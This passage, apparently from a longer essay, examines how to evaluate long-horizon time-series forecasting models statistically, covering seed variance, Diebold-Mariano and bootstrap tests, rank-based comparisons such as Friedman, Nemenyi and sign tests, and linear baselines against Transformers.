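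Across four models and seven datasets, Tian and colleagues found spreads in MSE of 0.003 to 0.009. The spread was 0.005 to 0.009 on ETTh1 and 0.004 to 0.007 on ETTm1. They link the larger spread on ETTh1 to its small size, which is plausible, since it has a quarter as many rows as ETTm1. But size can't be the only cause, because the spread on ETTm1 is only slightly smaller.

They use these figures to argue that the methods are about equally stable. Comparing the figures with the gaps between the ten models in their main table raises a different issue.

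| Dataset | Lowest MSE | Second lowest | Gap | Spread of TimeFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | TimeFT, 0.348 | xPatch, 0.354 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| ETTm2 | TimeFT, 0.255 | TimeMosaic, 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| ETTh1 | TimeMosaic, 0.412 | TimeFT, 0.417 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| ETTh2 | xPatch, 0.354 | TimeFT and TimeMixer, 0.358 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Weather | xPatch, 0.224 | TimeMixer, 0.227 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
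| Electricity | TimeFT, 0.165 | TimeFilter, 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Traffic | TimeFT and TimeFilter, 0.420 | – | 0 | 0.008 |

The gap between first and second place is larger than TimeFT's own spread only on ETTm1, and only barely. The paper also doesn't say whether the spread is a standard deviation or a standard error. If it is a standard error from three runs, the standard deviations are √3 times as large, or roughly 0.005 to 0.016.

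Brigato and colleagues report no standard deviations in their tables, but the difference between the mean and the best run is a rough substitute. For three runs with normally distributed scores, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. The next table shows this difference in MSE, averaged over the four horizons. It includes TimeXer, a Transformer that attends across both patches and channels, and omits Electricity, where some published entries duplicate entries for other datasets.

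| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0016 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 | 0.0045 | 0.0048 |
| ETTh2 | 0.0008 | 0.0057 | 0.0042 | 0.0060 | 0.0024 |
| ETTm1 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | 0.0051 | 0.0158 | 0.0067 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0000 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 |
| Weather | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 0.0065 | 0.0020 |
| Exchange | 0.0201 | 0.0210 | 0.0374 | 33,704 | 0.0306 |

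DLinear's results hardly vary between runs except on Exchange, as one would expect of a linear model. TimeMixer varies the most on four of the six datasets, and its spread on Weather is more than six times PatchTST's. One model's spread is therefore a poor guide to another's, so researchers have to measure the noise for each model they compare.

Scores at a single horizon are also noisier than averages over four. If the four errors vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of their average is half that of each one. OrangeTree's 0.008 on ETTh1 would then correspond to about 0.016 at a single horizon. Most of the scores that results tables print in bold are for single horizons.

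### Mean run and best run

The 33,704 in the last table is the actual difference between TimeMixer's mean MSE over three runs on Exchange (33,705) and its best (1.40). The failure is concentrated at a horizon of 336 steps, where the mean was 134,815 and the best was 1.58. If only one of the three runs failed there, its MSE was about 404,000, which means a typical error of more than 600 training standard deviations.

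Brigato and colleagues describe TimeMixer as the only model with convergence problems, but their results suggest milder problems with PatchTST and TimeXer. PatchTST's three runs on a Beijing air-quality dataset at 96 steps have a mean of 1.667 and a best of 0.518, so if two were near 0.518, the third was near 4. Averaged over all horizons on that dataset, PatchTST ranks last of the five models by mean and second by best run. TimeXer's mean on a benzene-concentration dataset at 96 steps is 27 times its best run.

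The rankings across all 14 of their datasets also change. By mean absolute error, iTransformer has the best average rank when the researchers use mean scores (2.86, against 2.93 for TimeMixer). When they use best runs, TimeMixer leads with 2.64 and iTransformer's average rank worsens to 3.07.

Whether to prefer the best run's score or the mean depends on how the best run was chosen. A user can train five models and keep the one with the lowest validation error, so that model's score reflects what they could achieve in practice. Choosing the run by test error is as misleading as choosing the look-back window by test error. If the noise is normal, the lowest error among five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest among ten is 1.54 below. Given OrangeTree's spread on ETTh1, reporting the best of five would lower its error by about 0.009 without improving the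 model, which is more than its lead on that dataset.

Averaging the forecasts of several runs is another legitimate way to use them. It lowers the error by an exact amount. If ŷ_m is the forecast of run m, ȳ the average of M such forecasts and z the true value, then

(ȳ − z)² = (1/M) · Σ_m (ŷ_m − z)² − (1/M) · Σ_m (ŷ_m − ȳ)²

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the single runs, and the second is how much the runs disagree. The squared error of an averaged forecast is therefore never higher than the average for its runs, and models whose runs disagree most gain the most from averaging, so a fair table treats every model the same way. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026), which forecasts gas-well output, averages five trained models for its own method and for each of the three strongest baselines.

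### A worked example

In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, TimeMosaic scores 0.412 ± 0.005 on ETTh1 and TimeFT 0.417 ± 0.006. Assume that the spreads are standard deviations over three runs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.005²/3 + 0.006²/3) ≈ 0.0045

The difference of 0.005 is only 1.1 standard errors. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from a TimeFT lead of 0.008 to a TimeMosaic lead of 0.018, so the order is undecided. If the printed spreads are standard errors, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.0078 and the order is even less certain.

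Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it, so a measured 0.005 is compatible with a true value from 0.003 to 0.03. Five runs lower the upper limit to about three times the measured value, which is a good reason to prefer five to three.

### How many runs a gap requires

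Suppose two models have the same standard deviation s between runs, and their true average scores differ by d. With n runs each, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% test, d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 · 2.8² · s²/d² ≈ 16 · s²/d²

runs per model. The table applies this to spreads in the range that recent papers report.

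| Standard deviation between runs | Gap of 0.002 | Gap of 0.005 | Gap of 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.008 | 256 | 41 | 11 |

OrangeTree has a standard deviation of 0.001 on Weather, so four runs would be enough to detect a gap of 0.002. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when so few runs are required, so one or two more are advisable.

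Training each model 100 times is impractical on the large datasets. Tian and colleagues measured about an hour per training pass over the Traffic dataset on a consumer graphics card. At ten passes per run, 100 runs at a single horizon would take about six weeks.

Solving the formula for d gives the smallest gap that n runs can reliably detect, d ≈ 4s/√n. For s = 0.005, this is about 0.012 with three runs and 0.009 with five. A researcher who can do only five runs and finds a gap of 0.002 should call the models tied. A difference that takes 100 runs to detect is unlikely to matter to anyone choosing a forecaster.

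### What seeds can't measure

Runs can agree closely and still all be poor for the same reason. On Exchange at 336 steps, DLinear has a mean MSE of 2.210 and a best run of 2.170 in the tables of Brigato and colleagues, while repeating the last value gave 0.305 in the 2022 comparison. The three DLinear runs used the same hyperparameters, and the search had most likely picked bad ones, in which case more seeds would have given similarly bad scores.

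Repeating the search as well would reveal this kind of error. Brigato and colleagues did so for some models and datasets at a horizon of 96, running two independent searches and training three models after each. The two averages were close except for PatchTST on the Beijing data and TimeXer on the benzene data, the same two cases in which the mean was far above the best run.

Each dataset has one test period, which stays the same when a model is retrained, so a model that suits those months will suit them under every seed. Neighbouring test windows overlap, so the period contains far fewer non-overlapping windows than the window count suggests.

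| Dataset | Separate windows, H = 96 | Separate windows, H = 720 |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 30 | 4 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 120 | 16 |
| Electricity | 54 | 7 |
| Traffic | 36 | 4 |
| Weather | 109 | 14 |
| Exchange | 15 | 2 |

The effective sample size expresses the same idea for any series of correlated errors. If ρ_k is the correlation between the errors of windows k steps apart, N windows carry about as much information as

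N_eff = N / (1 + 2 · Σ_k ρ_k)

independent ones. As a rough model, suppose each target step has its own independent error, shared by every window that covers it. Windows k steps apart share H − k of their H steps, so ρ_k = 1 − k/H. The denominator then adds up to exactly H, and N_eff is about N/H. For ETTh1 at 720 steps, 2,161 windows are worth about three.

Real errors can be more strongly correlated than that, because a cold spell or a holiday affects many steps in a row. Having multiple channels helps less than one might hope, because the 862 road sensors in Traffic are all affected by the same public holidays and the seven ETT channels come from a single transformer.

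Suppose model A's MSE minus model B's is −0.03, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.02 in four separate 30-day stretches of ETTh1. A ranks ahead of B by 0.005 on average, with a standard error of 0.012 across the stretches. Training each model with a thousand seeds would measure A's average lead in those four months very precisely, but the standard error would still be 0.012.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists have a standard test for this problem. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed it in 1995 to judge whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance. Let e_A,i and e_B,i be the errors of the two forecasts on test window i, for instance their MSEs on that window. The test works on the differences

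δ_i = e_A,i − e_B,i

and divides their mean by its standard error:

DM = δ̄ / √(V/N), with V = γ₀ + 2 · (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{H−1})

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γ_k is their covariance k windows apart. The covariances correct for the overlap. Without them, the test would treat all N windows as independent. In a large sample, a DM value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes that the differences are stationary, meaning that their average, variance and covariances don't change over the test period. This looks doubtful on ETTh2. In the batch-size experiment by Qiu and colleagues, PatchTST's error was slightly lower than FEDformer's over most of the test period but far higher over the last 113 windows, so the average difference over the whole period doesn't describe either part.

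It also needs a test period much longer than the horizon. On Exchange at 720 steps, a researcher would have to estimate 719 covariances from 798 differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold later proposed a small-sample correction, which multiplies DM by

√((N + 1 − 2H + H(H − 1)/N) / N)

The factor is 0.97 for ETTh1 at 96 steps and 0.67 at 720. For Exchange at 720 steps it is 0.10, so even a DM statistic of 10 would shrink to about 1.

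The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test compares two fixed sets of forecasts, so it accounts for variation over the test period but not between training seeds. If each model has several runs, averaging each window's error over those runs before taking the difference between models reduces the seed noise. If the claim is about architectures in general, the remaining seed variance has to be added to the uncertainty estimate.

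### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand. Drawing single windows at random would break the overlap between neighbours and, in the rough model above, give a standard error about √H times too small, or 27 times at 720 steps. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive windows instead:

1. Compute the difference δ_i for every test window.
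2. Choose a block length of at least H, and longer if the errors stay correlated for longer.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they contain N windows, and average their differences.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval for the gap.

The block bootstrap requires no formula for the variance and works for medians or ratios as well as means. Like the Diebold-Mariano test, it assumes that the differences are stationary. It also needs many blocks. ETTm1 at 96 steps has room for 17 week-long blocks, which is workable. Exchange at 720 steps has 79 possible starting points for a block of 720 windows, and any two of those blocks share at least 642 windows. The resampled averages would hardly differ, so the interval would be far too narrow.

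Noise is easier to measure when the test series don't overlap. Abraha and Lucet scored each method on thousands of separate wells, so they could resample whole wells. In British Columbia, with 3,244 test wells, PatchTST's MSE was 5.5% lower than that of their own diffusion model, and the bootstrap confirmed the difference. In Pennsylvania, with 2,472 test wells, PatchTST was 0.7% ahead, but the 95% interval ran from 2.9% in its favour to 1.5% in favour of the diffusion model. A gap of 0.002 on an MSE of 0.417 is 0.5%, and four separate months are unlikely to settle it when some 2,500 separate wells couldn't settle a gap of 0.7%.

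On the Pennsylvania data, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the well-by-well differences between the two methods by size, favoured the diffusion model (p = 0.021). That model had the lower error on 53.4% of wells. A few wells with large errors affect the mean more than they affect the ranks. Abraha and Lucet called the comparison unresolved, which seems right.

### Why papers rarely use these tests, and what to do instead

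Both tests need the error of every window for both models. A baseline copied from another paper has only one number per horizon, so neither test can be run, and the usual code prints only the overall average. Authors also have little reason to compute an interval, because a correct one would be wide enough to cover most of the gaps that papers report.

Saving the forecasts would remove the first obstacle. Abraha and Lucet archived theirs for two of their three regions, with a script that recomputes 91 of the published figures. For the long-horizon benchmarks, a file with one MSE per window, model and seed would be enough for either test and take up little space.

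A reasonable minimum is five seeds each for the proposed model and its closest rivals, all run with the same code. The table should give the mean and the standard deviation, with the standard deviation labelled as such. The researcher should set a rule for failed runs in advance, based on validation error, such as retraining any run whose error is more than twice the median of its group. The rule has to apply to every model, and the paper should report how many runs were removed, since a user of TimeMixer on Exchange would want to know that some training runs fail.

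When the gap between first and second place is within the noise, both scores can be bolded. At long horizons, the number of separate windows belongs next to the score. The ETT datasets also offer a second test period that requires no retraining. The standard split leaves out the last 3,020 hours of each hourly series, slightly more than the official test set covers, and any saved model can forecast them. Those months are further from the training data, so every model's errors may be higher, but a lead that holds in both periods is much better evidence than the same lead over a hundred seeds in one period.

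## Turning scores into a ranking

Testing six models on eight datasets at four horizons gives 192 mean squared errors. Most readers want to know which model is best, and researchers usually answer by bolding the best scores, counting wins, averaging the errors or averaging the ranks. Each method can produce a different winner from the same errors.

### Four ways to sum up a table

The errors below are invented. Bold and underlining mark first and second place, as before.

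| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.300** | 0.303 | <u>0.301</u> |
| 2 | **0.400** | 0.403 | <u>0.401</u> |
| 3 | **0.200** | 0.203 | <u>0.201</u> |
| 4 | 0.350 | <u>0.340</u> | **0.330** |
| 5 | 0.260 | **0.240** | <u>0.250</u> |
| 6 | 1.000 | **0.700** | <u>0.900</u> |
| Wins | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| Average MSE | 0.418 | **0.365** | 0.397 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 2.17 | **1.83** |

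A has the most wins, B the lowest average error and C the best average rank.

A's three wins are by 0.001 each, while on dataset 6 its error is 43% higher than B's. Neither bold type nor a win count shows the size of these differences. Given the spreads between training runs that recent papers report, all three of A's wins could go to C in a second set of runs, leaving A with no wins and C with four. Underlining adds a little information, since it shows that C is never last. *Chimera* (2024), which presents a state-space forecaster, marks the first, second and third best results in different colours, but these also show only the order of the scores.

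A win count also depends on what counts as a case. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a frozen language model to forecasting, reports the best result in 36 of 40 cases on eight benchmarks. Eight benchmarks at four horizons make 32 cases, so the other eight are presumably the averages over the horizons, which count the same results again. The row of first places under its table lists 36 for the new method, 17 for PatchTST and 1 for DLinear, which adds up to 54, more than the number of cases. Some cases must therefore count for two models, either because they tied or because one led on squared error and the other on absolute error, so "36 of 40" does not mean that other models came first in only four cases.

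Averaging the errors preserves the size of the margins, but gives the most weight to datasets with large errors. In the invented table, B leads only because of dataset 6. Without that row, C has the lowest average, 0.297 against 0.298 for B. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, a standard guide to such comparisons in machine learning, Demšar (2006) objects that errors from different fields may not be comparable at all, and that one excellent or terrible result can outweigh all the others. He accepts averages for sets of closely related problems, but the currencies, weather and road sensors in the forecasting suite are hardly closely related.

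For the average rank, the researcher orders the k models on each of N datasets, gives the best rank 1 and averages. If r_ij is the rank of model j on dataset i,

R_j = (1/N) · Σ_i r_ij

No single dataset can then move a model's average by more than (k − 1)/N. The price is that the size of the margins disappears again. The average rank is really another way of writing a win rate. Let W_j be the share of all one-to-one comparisons that model j wins, counting ties as half. Then

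R_j = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − W_j)

In the invented table, C wins 7 of its 12 comparisons, so its average rank is 1 + 2 × 5/12 = 1.83. Unlike average rank, the usual win count gives a model no credit for coming second.

Both measures also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on one dataset and B beats A on another, so each has an average rank of 1.5. Now add three near-copies of B, each slightly worse than B on both datasets. A ranks first and fifth, an average of 3, while B ranks second and first and keeps its 1.5. B is now well ahead, although neither model's scores have changed. Including several variants of PatchTST could favour PatchTST in the same way. Near-copies that sometimes beat the original can also lower its win count by taking first places from it.

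The large benchmarks use different ranking methods. According to Brigato and colleagues, the Time-Series-Library averages MSE over datasets, while TFB and BasicTS+ count wins, without statistical tests.

### Five champions under the same tuning

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in their hyperparameter searches. They found that small changes to the experimental set-up or evaluation metric undermine the common belief that new models keep advancing the state of the art.

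The 2025 preprint of the study reached the same conclusion with five models and more than 3,500 networks. Its 14 datasets include the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange, but not Traffic. The other seven are mostly far longer, with up to 3.8 million time steps, and include brain recordings, Australian rainfall and pedestrian counts. All five models had the same number of tuning trials, and tuning alone cut DLinear's error on Weather by 15% at a horizon of 96 steps.

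The table compares each model's results in its own paper with its results in the preprint. The first column gives the share of MSE comparisons that the model won in its own paper. The other columns use the preprint's mean MSE over three runs and four horizons.

| Model | Wins in its own paper | Datasets won, of 14 | Average rank | Average MSE | Average MSE without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
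| DLinear | 50.0% | **3** | 3.21 | 0.797 | 0.505 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | **3** | **2.93** | 0.738 | 0.505 |
| iTransformer | 33.3% (71.4% with ETT merged) | 2 | **2.93** | **0.570** | **0.483** |
| TimeMixer | 93.8% (81.2% with tuning) | **3** | 3.00 | 2,408 | 2,593 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | **3** | **2.93** | 0.712 | 0.486 |

If all five models were equally good, each would have an expected average rank of 3. The actual average ranks are between 2.93 and 3.21. The wins are split almost evenly, and the model with the lowest average error has the fewest. TimeMixer's average error is useless because it includes the failed runs on Exchange.

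TimeMixer's win on Electricity depends on a corrected score. The preprint's main table repeats the model's ETTm2 score under Electricity, so the ranking uses 0.156, from another table in the same paper. TimeMixer also ranks first on the benzene data, but its lead over DLinear is less than 0.0001.

The win rates in the first column could all be correct, because each model competed against a different, mostly older set of rivals, with settings that its own designers chose. PatchTST's 87.5% against the Transformers of 2021 and TimeMixer's 93.8% a little later therefore don't show which of the two is better. The rates also depend on tuning. TimeMixer's fell from 93.8% with uniform settings to 81.2% when its designers tuned every model.

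### Choices that move the winner

The largest gap in the table is iTransformer's lead in average MSE, 0.570 against 0.712 for TimeXer. Nearly all of it comes from MotorImagery, a dataset with 64 channels of brain activity, where iTransformer's error is 1.69 and the other four models' errors range from 3.65 to 4.59. TimeXer's error there is 1.96 higher than iTransformer's, which, averaged over the 14 datasets, accounts for 0.140 of the 0.142 gap. When Brigato and colleagues removed MotorImagery, iTransformer stayed first, but its lead shrank to 0.003.

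That is a good reason to distrust the average, though the MotorImagery result itself looks real. iTransformer had the lowest error at all four horizons, and its mean over three runs was lower than every other model's best run. This is useful to someone forecasting many related channels of brain activity, but not to someone forecasting electricity demand.

The choice of horizons can matter more. Brigato and colleagues took six datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and Exchange) and left out one horizon at a time. These are the average MSEs of four models:

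| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models win across the four cases. DLinear goes from last place to first when the 336-step results are left out. Other studies do use fewer horizons. BasicTS+ used only 336 steps for its long-horizon comparison, and TFB based its analysis of data characteristics on 96 steps.

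Here too, most of the instability comes from a single dataset. DLinear's error on Exchange was 2.21 at 336 steps, far above the other models' errors, and 0.57 at 720 steps, far below them. The ETT errors in the same average are only 0.1 to 0.7, so those two Exchange results determine DLinear's rank. Recomputing the four cases from the preprint's full results without Exchange puts PatchTST first every time, by 0.006 to 0.008. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against averaging raw errors over a suite that includes Exchange, and weaker evidence that the order of these models is arbitrary. PatchTST's steady lead also calls for caution, since four of the five remaining datasets are ETT sets.

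Merging rows can also change the result. In its own paper, iTransformer had the lowest MSE in 12 of 36 separate comparisons (33.3%). The paper also averaged over horizons and combined the four ETT sets into one row, on the grounds that they are similar, which raised the share to five of seven (71.4%). For absolute error, the share rose from 47.2% to 85.7%. The argument for merging is sound, because the ETT sets come from only two recordings, and leaving them separate would have favoured models that happen to suit those recordings. But researchers who see both results before deciding whether to merge will usually choose the more favourable one.

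The simplest way to change a ranking is to leave out a competing model. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would have had the lowest average MSE in the preprint. The TimeXer paper did not include TimeMixer, although it was available. Brigato and colleagues also note that recent papers seldom include N-BEATS, a network of stacked fully connected layers that ranked in the top three in the Time-Series-Library's comparison.

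Ranking the models by their best run instead of their mean also breaks the three-way tie for the best average rank, leaving PatchTST alone in first place with 2.71.

### The Friedman test

The Friedman test checks whether the models' average ranks differ more than they would if the models were ranked at random on each dataset. Brigato and colleagues applied it after adding a sixth model, iPatch, which they had built for the purpose. iPatch combines iTransformer's attention across channels with attention across successive cycles of the series. It had the best average rank and the second-lowest average MSE and MAE, so an ordinary paper could have presented it as the new best model.

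The rank sums S_j, which are the average ranks multiplied by 14, are as follows.

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer | iPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.43 | **3.07** |
| Rank sum | 52 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 48 | **43** |

With N datasets and k models, the test statistic is

χ² = 12 / (N·k·(k + 1)) · Σ_j S_j² − 3N(k + 1)

The squares of the six rank sums add up to 14,462, so

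χ² = 12 / (14 · 6 · 7) · 14,462 − 3 · 14 · 7 = 295.14 − 294 = 1.14

Under random ordering, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, so a value of 1.14 has a p-value of 0.95. Six models ranked at random on each of 14 datasets would have average ranks at least this far apart 95% of the time.

Demšar calls the statistic too conservative and prefers a corrected version by Iman and Davenport:

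F = (N − 1)·χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

This gives 0.22, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 2.4. The correction doesn't help iPatch.

### How far apart ranks must be

Had the Friedman test rejected equality, the next step would have been to find which models differ. The Nemenyi test compares every pair. Two average ranks differ significantly if they are further apart than the critical difference

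CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q is a tabulated constant that grows with the number of models. For six models at the 5% level it is 2.850, so on 14 datasets

CD = 2.850 · √(42 / 84) = 2.02

The best and worst of the six models are 0.64 apart. A gap of that size would become significant with about 138 datasets.

The same calculation works for any published table of ranks. The Hildesheim study compared ten model versions on seven standard datasets, which gives a critical difference of 5.1 in average rank. The Friedman test rejects the hypothesis that all ten perform equally, with a p-value of about 0.005. But only three of the 45 pairs differ by more than 5.1, and in all three the lower-ranked model is a version of Crossformer. PatchTST's average rank of 2.14 is not significantly better than DLinear's 5.43.

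The Nemenyi test compares every pair of models, which raises the difference in average rank needed for significance. A researcher who planned from the start to compare one new model with the others can use the Bonferroni-Dunn test instead. With six models, it corrects for five comparisons rather than 15, so q falls to 2.576 and the critical difference to 1.82. Demšar gives an example where the choice of test changes the result. Four versions of a decision-tree program, tested on 14 datasets, had average ranks from 1.96 to 3.14. The Friedman test rejected equality, but the Nemenyi test found no pair that differed, because the largest gap was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. The Bonferroni-Dunn critical difference was 1.16, so comparing the other versions with the untuned program did find a difference.

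Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against using Nemenyi-type tests at all. Because average ranks depend on the pool of models, model A can differ significantly from model B when the table also includes C, D and E, but not when it includes three other models. They recommend tests that use only the scores of the two models being compared, such as the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

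### Eleven wins out of fourteen

The sign test counts the datasets on which one model beats the other. If the two are equally good and the datasets are independent, the results are like a series of fair coin tosses.

iPatch had a lower error than iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. Brigato and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05, mark it as significant and conclude that iPatch outperforms its predecessor. The exact probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is

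p = 2 · (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 940 / 16,384 = 0.057

where the four numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 wins. The result just misses the 5% level, which takes 12 wins. The table of critical values in Demšar does list 11 as enough for 14 datasets, probably because it relies on the normal approximation. That approximation puts the threshold at 7 + 1.96 · √14/2, or 10.7.

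The number of tests matters more than the small difference between 0.050 and 0.057. Brigato and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of the six models and found one result of this kind. If the models were all equally good, chance alone would produce an average of 15 × 0.057, or 0.86, such results. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the simplest correction divides the 5% among the 15 tests, which raises the threshold to 13 wins out of 14. However, iPatch is an upgrade of iTransformer, so this was the one comparison they had a reason to make in advance. A single planned test would need no correction, and its p-value would be 0.057.

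The sign test also does not account for the size of the wins. iPatch is ahead by 0.0005 or less on ETTh2 and the rainfall data, but behind by 0.44 on MotorImagery. As a result, its average MSE over all datasets is 0.604, against 0.570 for iTransformer, the model it is meant to improve on. The Wilcoxon test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two models, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of each model's wins. iTransformer's three wins are all among the five largest differences, and their ranks add up to 37 or 38. With 14 datasets, the smaller of the two sums must be 21 or less for significance, so this test gives no good evidence that iPatch is better.

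Demšar advises against leaving out wins that are within the noise when counting. If A beat B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, never by a significant margin, nobody would attribute all 1,000 results to chance. Printing two scores in bold because they are tied within the noise helps someone reading a single row, but a sign test over many datasets should still count every win.

### Few datasets, and not independent ones

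These tests have little power on benchmarks of the usual size. Suppose one model would win on 70% of all datasets like those in the benchmark. With 14 datasets, an exact sign test at the 5% level would detect the difference only 16% of the time. With eight datasets, the better model would have to win on all eight for the result to be significant, which would happen 6% of the time. Finding no significant difference on the standard suite therefore tells a researcher almost nothing about whether one model is better.

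The tests also assume that the datasets are independent, but the four ETT sets are not. iPatch beats iTransformer on 11 datasets, including all four ETT sets. If those four count as one dataset, iPatch wins on 8 of 11, and the p-value is 0.23. Counted the same way, the usual suite of eight shrinks to five, which is too few for the sign test to reach the 5% level, since even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625. Counting the two ETT recordings separately makes six datasets, and a model that won on all six would reach the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.031.

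Counting each horizon as a separate result makes this problem worse, although it seems to provide more data. If iPatch won at the same rate over 14 datasets at four horizons, it would have 44 wins out of 56, and a naive sign test would give a p-value of 0.00002. But the four horizons share a test period and most of what makes them hard to forecast. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoid repeating a dataset at several horizons in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, because they consider such repeats correlated tasks that add little insight. For a test across datasets, each dataset should contribute one score, averaged over horizons.

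These results don't show that the models are equal. A p-value of 0.95 means that the test found no difference, and with so little power it could easily have missed one. If two models split 14 datasets 7 to 7, the 95% interval for the first model's true win rate still runs from 23% to 77%. Demšar wrote of one undecided case that the data are "not sufficient to reach any conclusion". To show that two models are practically equal, a researcher would have to state beforehand which difference is too small to matter, say 2% of the error, and then show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. The preprint doesn't include such a test. Its evidence supports the claim that nobody has shown one of these models to be best overall, which is enough to undermine the win rates of 80 or 90% in the papers that introduced them.

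Critics could also reply that looking for one overall best model is the wrong test, since some models may reliably suit some kinds of data. Brigato and colleagues concede that this is possible, and found clear differences between models on MotorImagery and the benzene data. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto conclude that papers should report the conditions under which a model succeeds or fails, and give less space to its leaderboard rank.

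### What a defensible ranking reports

The researcher should fix the datasets, horizons, grouping and main measure before computing any test scores. In the standard suite, each dataset should get one score, except the ETT datasets, which should be combined into one or two. Exchange should be left out of any average of raw errors.

A ranking then needs one figure for how often a model wins and another for how much it wins by. Shchur and colleagues report both. The first is the win rate W_j from above. The second is a skill score, which measures how far a model reduces the error of a fixed baseline, in their case the seasonal naive forecast. If E_ij is the error of model j on task i and E_i0 that of the baseline,

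skill_j = 1 − exp[(1/N) · Σ_i log(E_ij / E_i0)]

The exponential of the average log ratio is the geometric mean of the ratios. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, and a dataset with large errors has no more weight than one with small errors. The choice of baseline doesn't change the order of the models. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one broken run can't dominate the average, and they assign the baseline's score to models that crash.

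The geometric mean is still sensitive to failures. Applied to the preprint's 14 datasets, with DLinear as the baseline, it puts iTransformer's error 7% below DLinear's, PatchTST's level with it and TimeXer's 13% above. Yet TimeXer's ordinary average error is 11% below DLinear's. The two averages disagree because of the benzene data, where all errors are tiny but a poor training run made TimeXer's 11 times as large as DLinear's. This barely changes the ordinary average, while the geometric mean gives it full weight. iTransformer's 7% advantage also depends on one dataset, and falls to 0.6% without MotorImagery. Whichever average a paper uses, it should show the result with each dataset left out in turn, which requires no extra training.

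To estimate uncertainty, Shchur and colleagues bootstrap whole tasks 1,000 times and compute 95% intervals for the win rate and skill score of each pair of models. They count one model as better than another only if the interval for its win rate lies entirely above 50%. This method needs many tasks, and with as few as 14 datasets the exact sign test is safer. For iPatch against iTransformer, resampling the 14 datasets gives an interval from 57% to 100%, which excludes 50% even though the exact test doesn't reach significance.

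The published table should keep every model's score on every dataset, since readers can compute any other summary from them. Pairwise wins, which the preprint prints, are also helpful. Models that the evidence doesn't separate should be grouped together without an order. Plots also need care, because the scale affects how large the differences look. Brigato and colleagues drew the same results as radar charts on two scales. Differences that looked large when each axis had its own absolute scale nearly vanished on a common relative scale.

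A ranking orders complete systems, including their normalisation, inputs and training. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) varies such design choices one at a time. For example, some models share all their weights across channels, while others add parameters specific to each channel, and published comparisons mix the two kinds. Running each model both ways was enough to reverse some rankings. A paper that attributes its model's rank to a new attention layer therefore has to report results for the same system without that layer.

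## Whether linear models match more complex ones

A ranking of complete systems seldom shows whether a Transformer's attention layers improve forecasts enough to justify their added complexity. Comparison with linear models is a more direct test, because they forecast the same steps from the same kind of window using little more than weighted sums of the inputs.

### The 2022 comparison

Zeng and colleagues tested the plain linear layer, DLinear and NLinear against five Transformers. The table compares the linear models with FEDformer, the strongest of the five Transformers, by average MSE over the four horizons on the three datasets with the most channels.

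| Dataset | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | DLinear's error relative to FEDformer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | **0.166** | **0.166** | 0.169 | 0.214 | −22% |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.434 | **0.433** | 0.610 | −29% |
| Weather | **0.246** | **0.246** | 0.254 | 0.309 | −20% |

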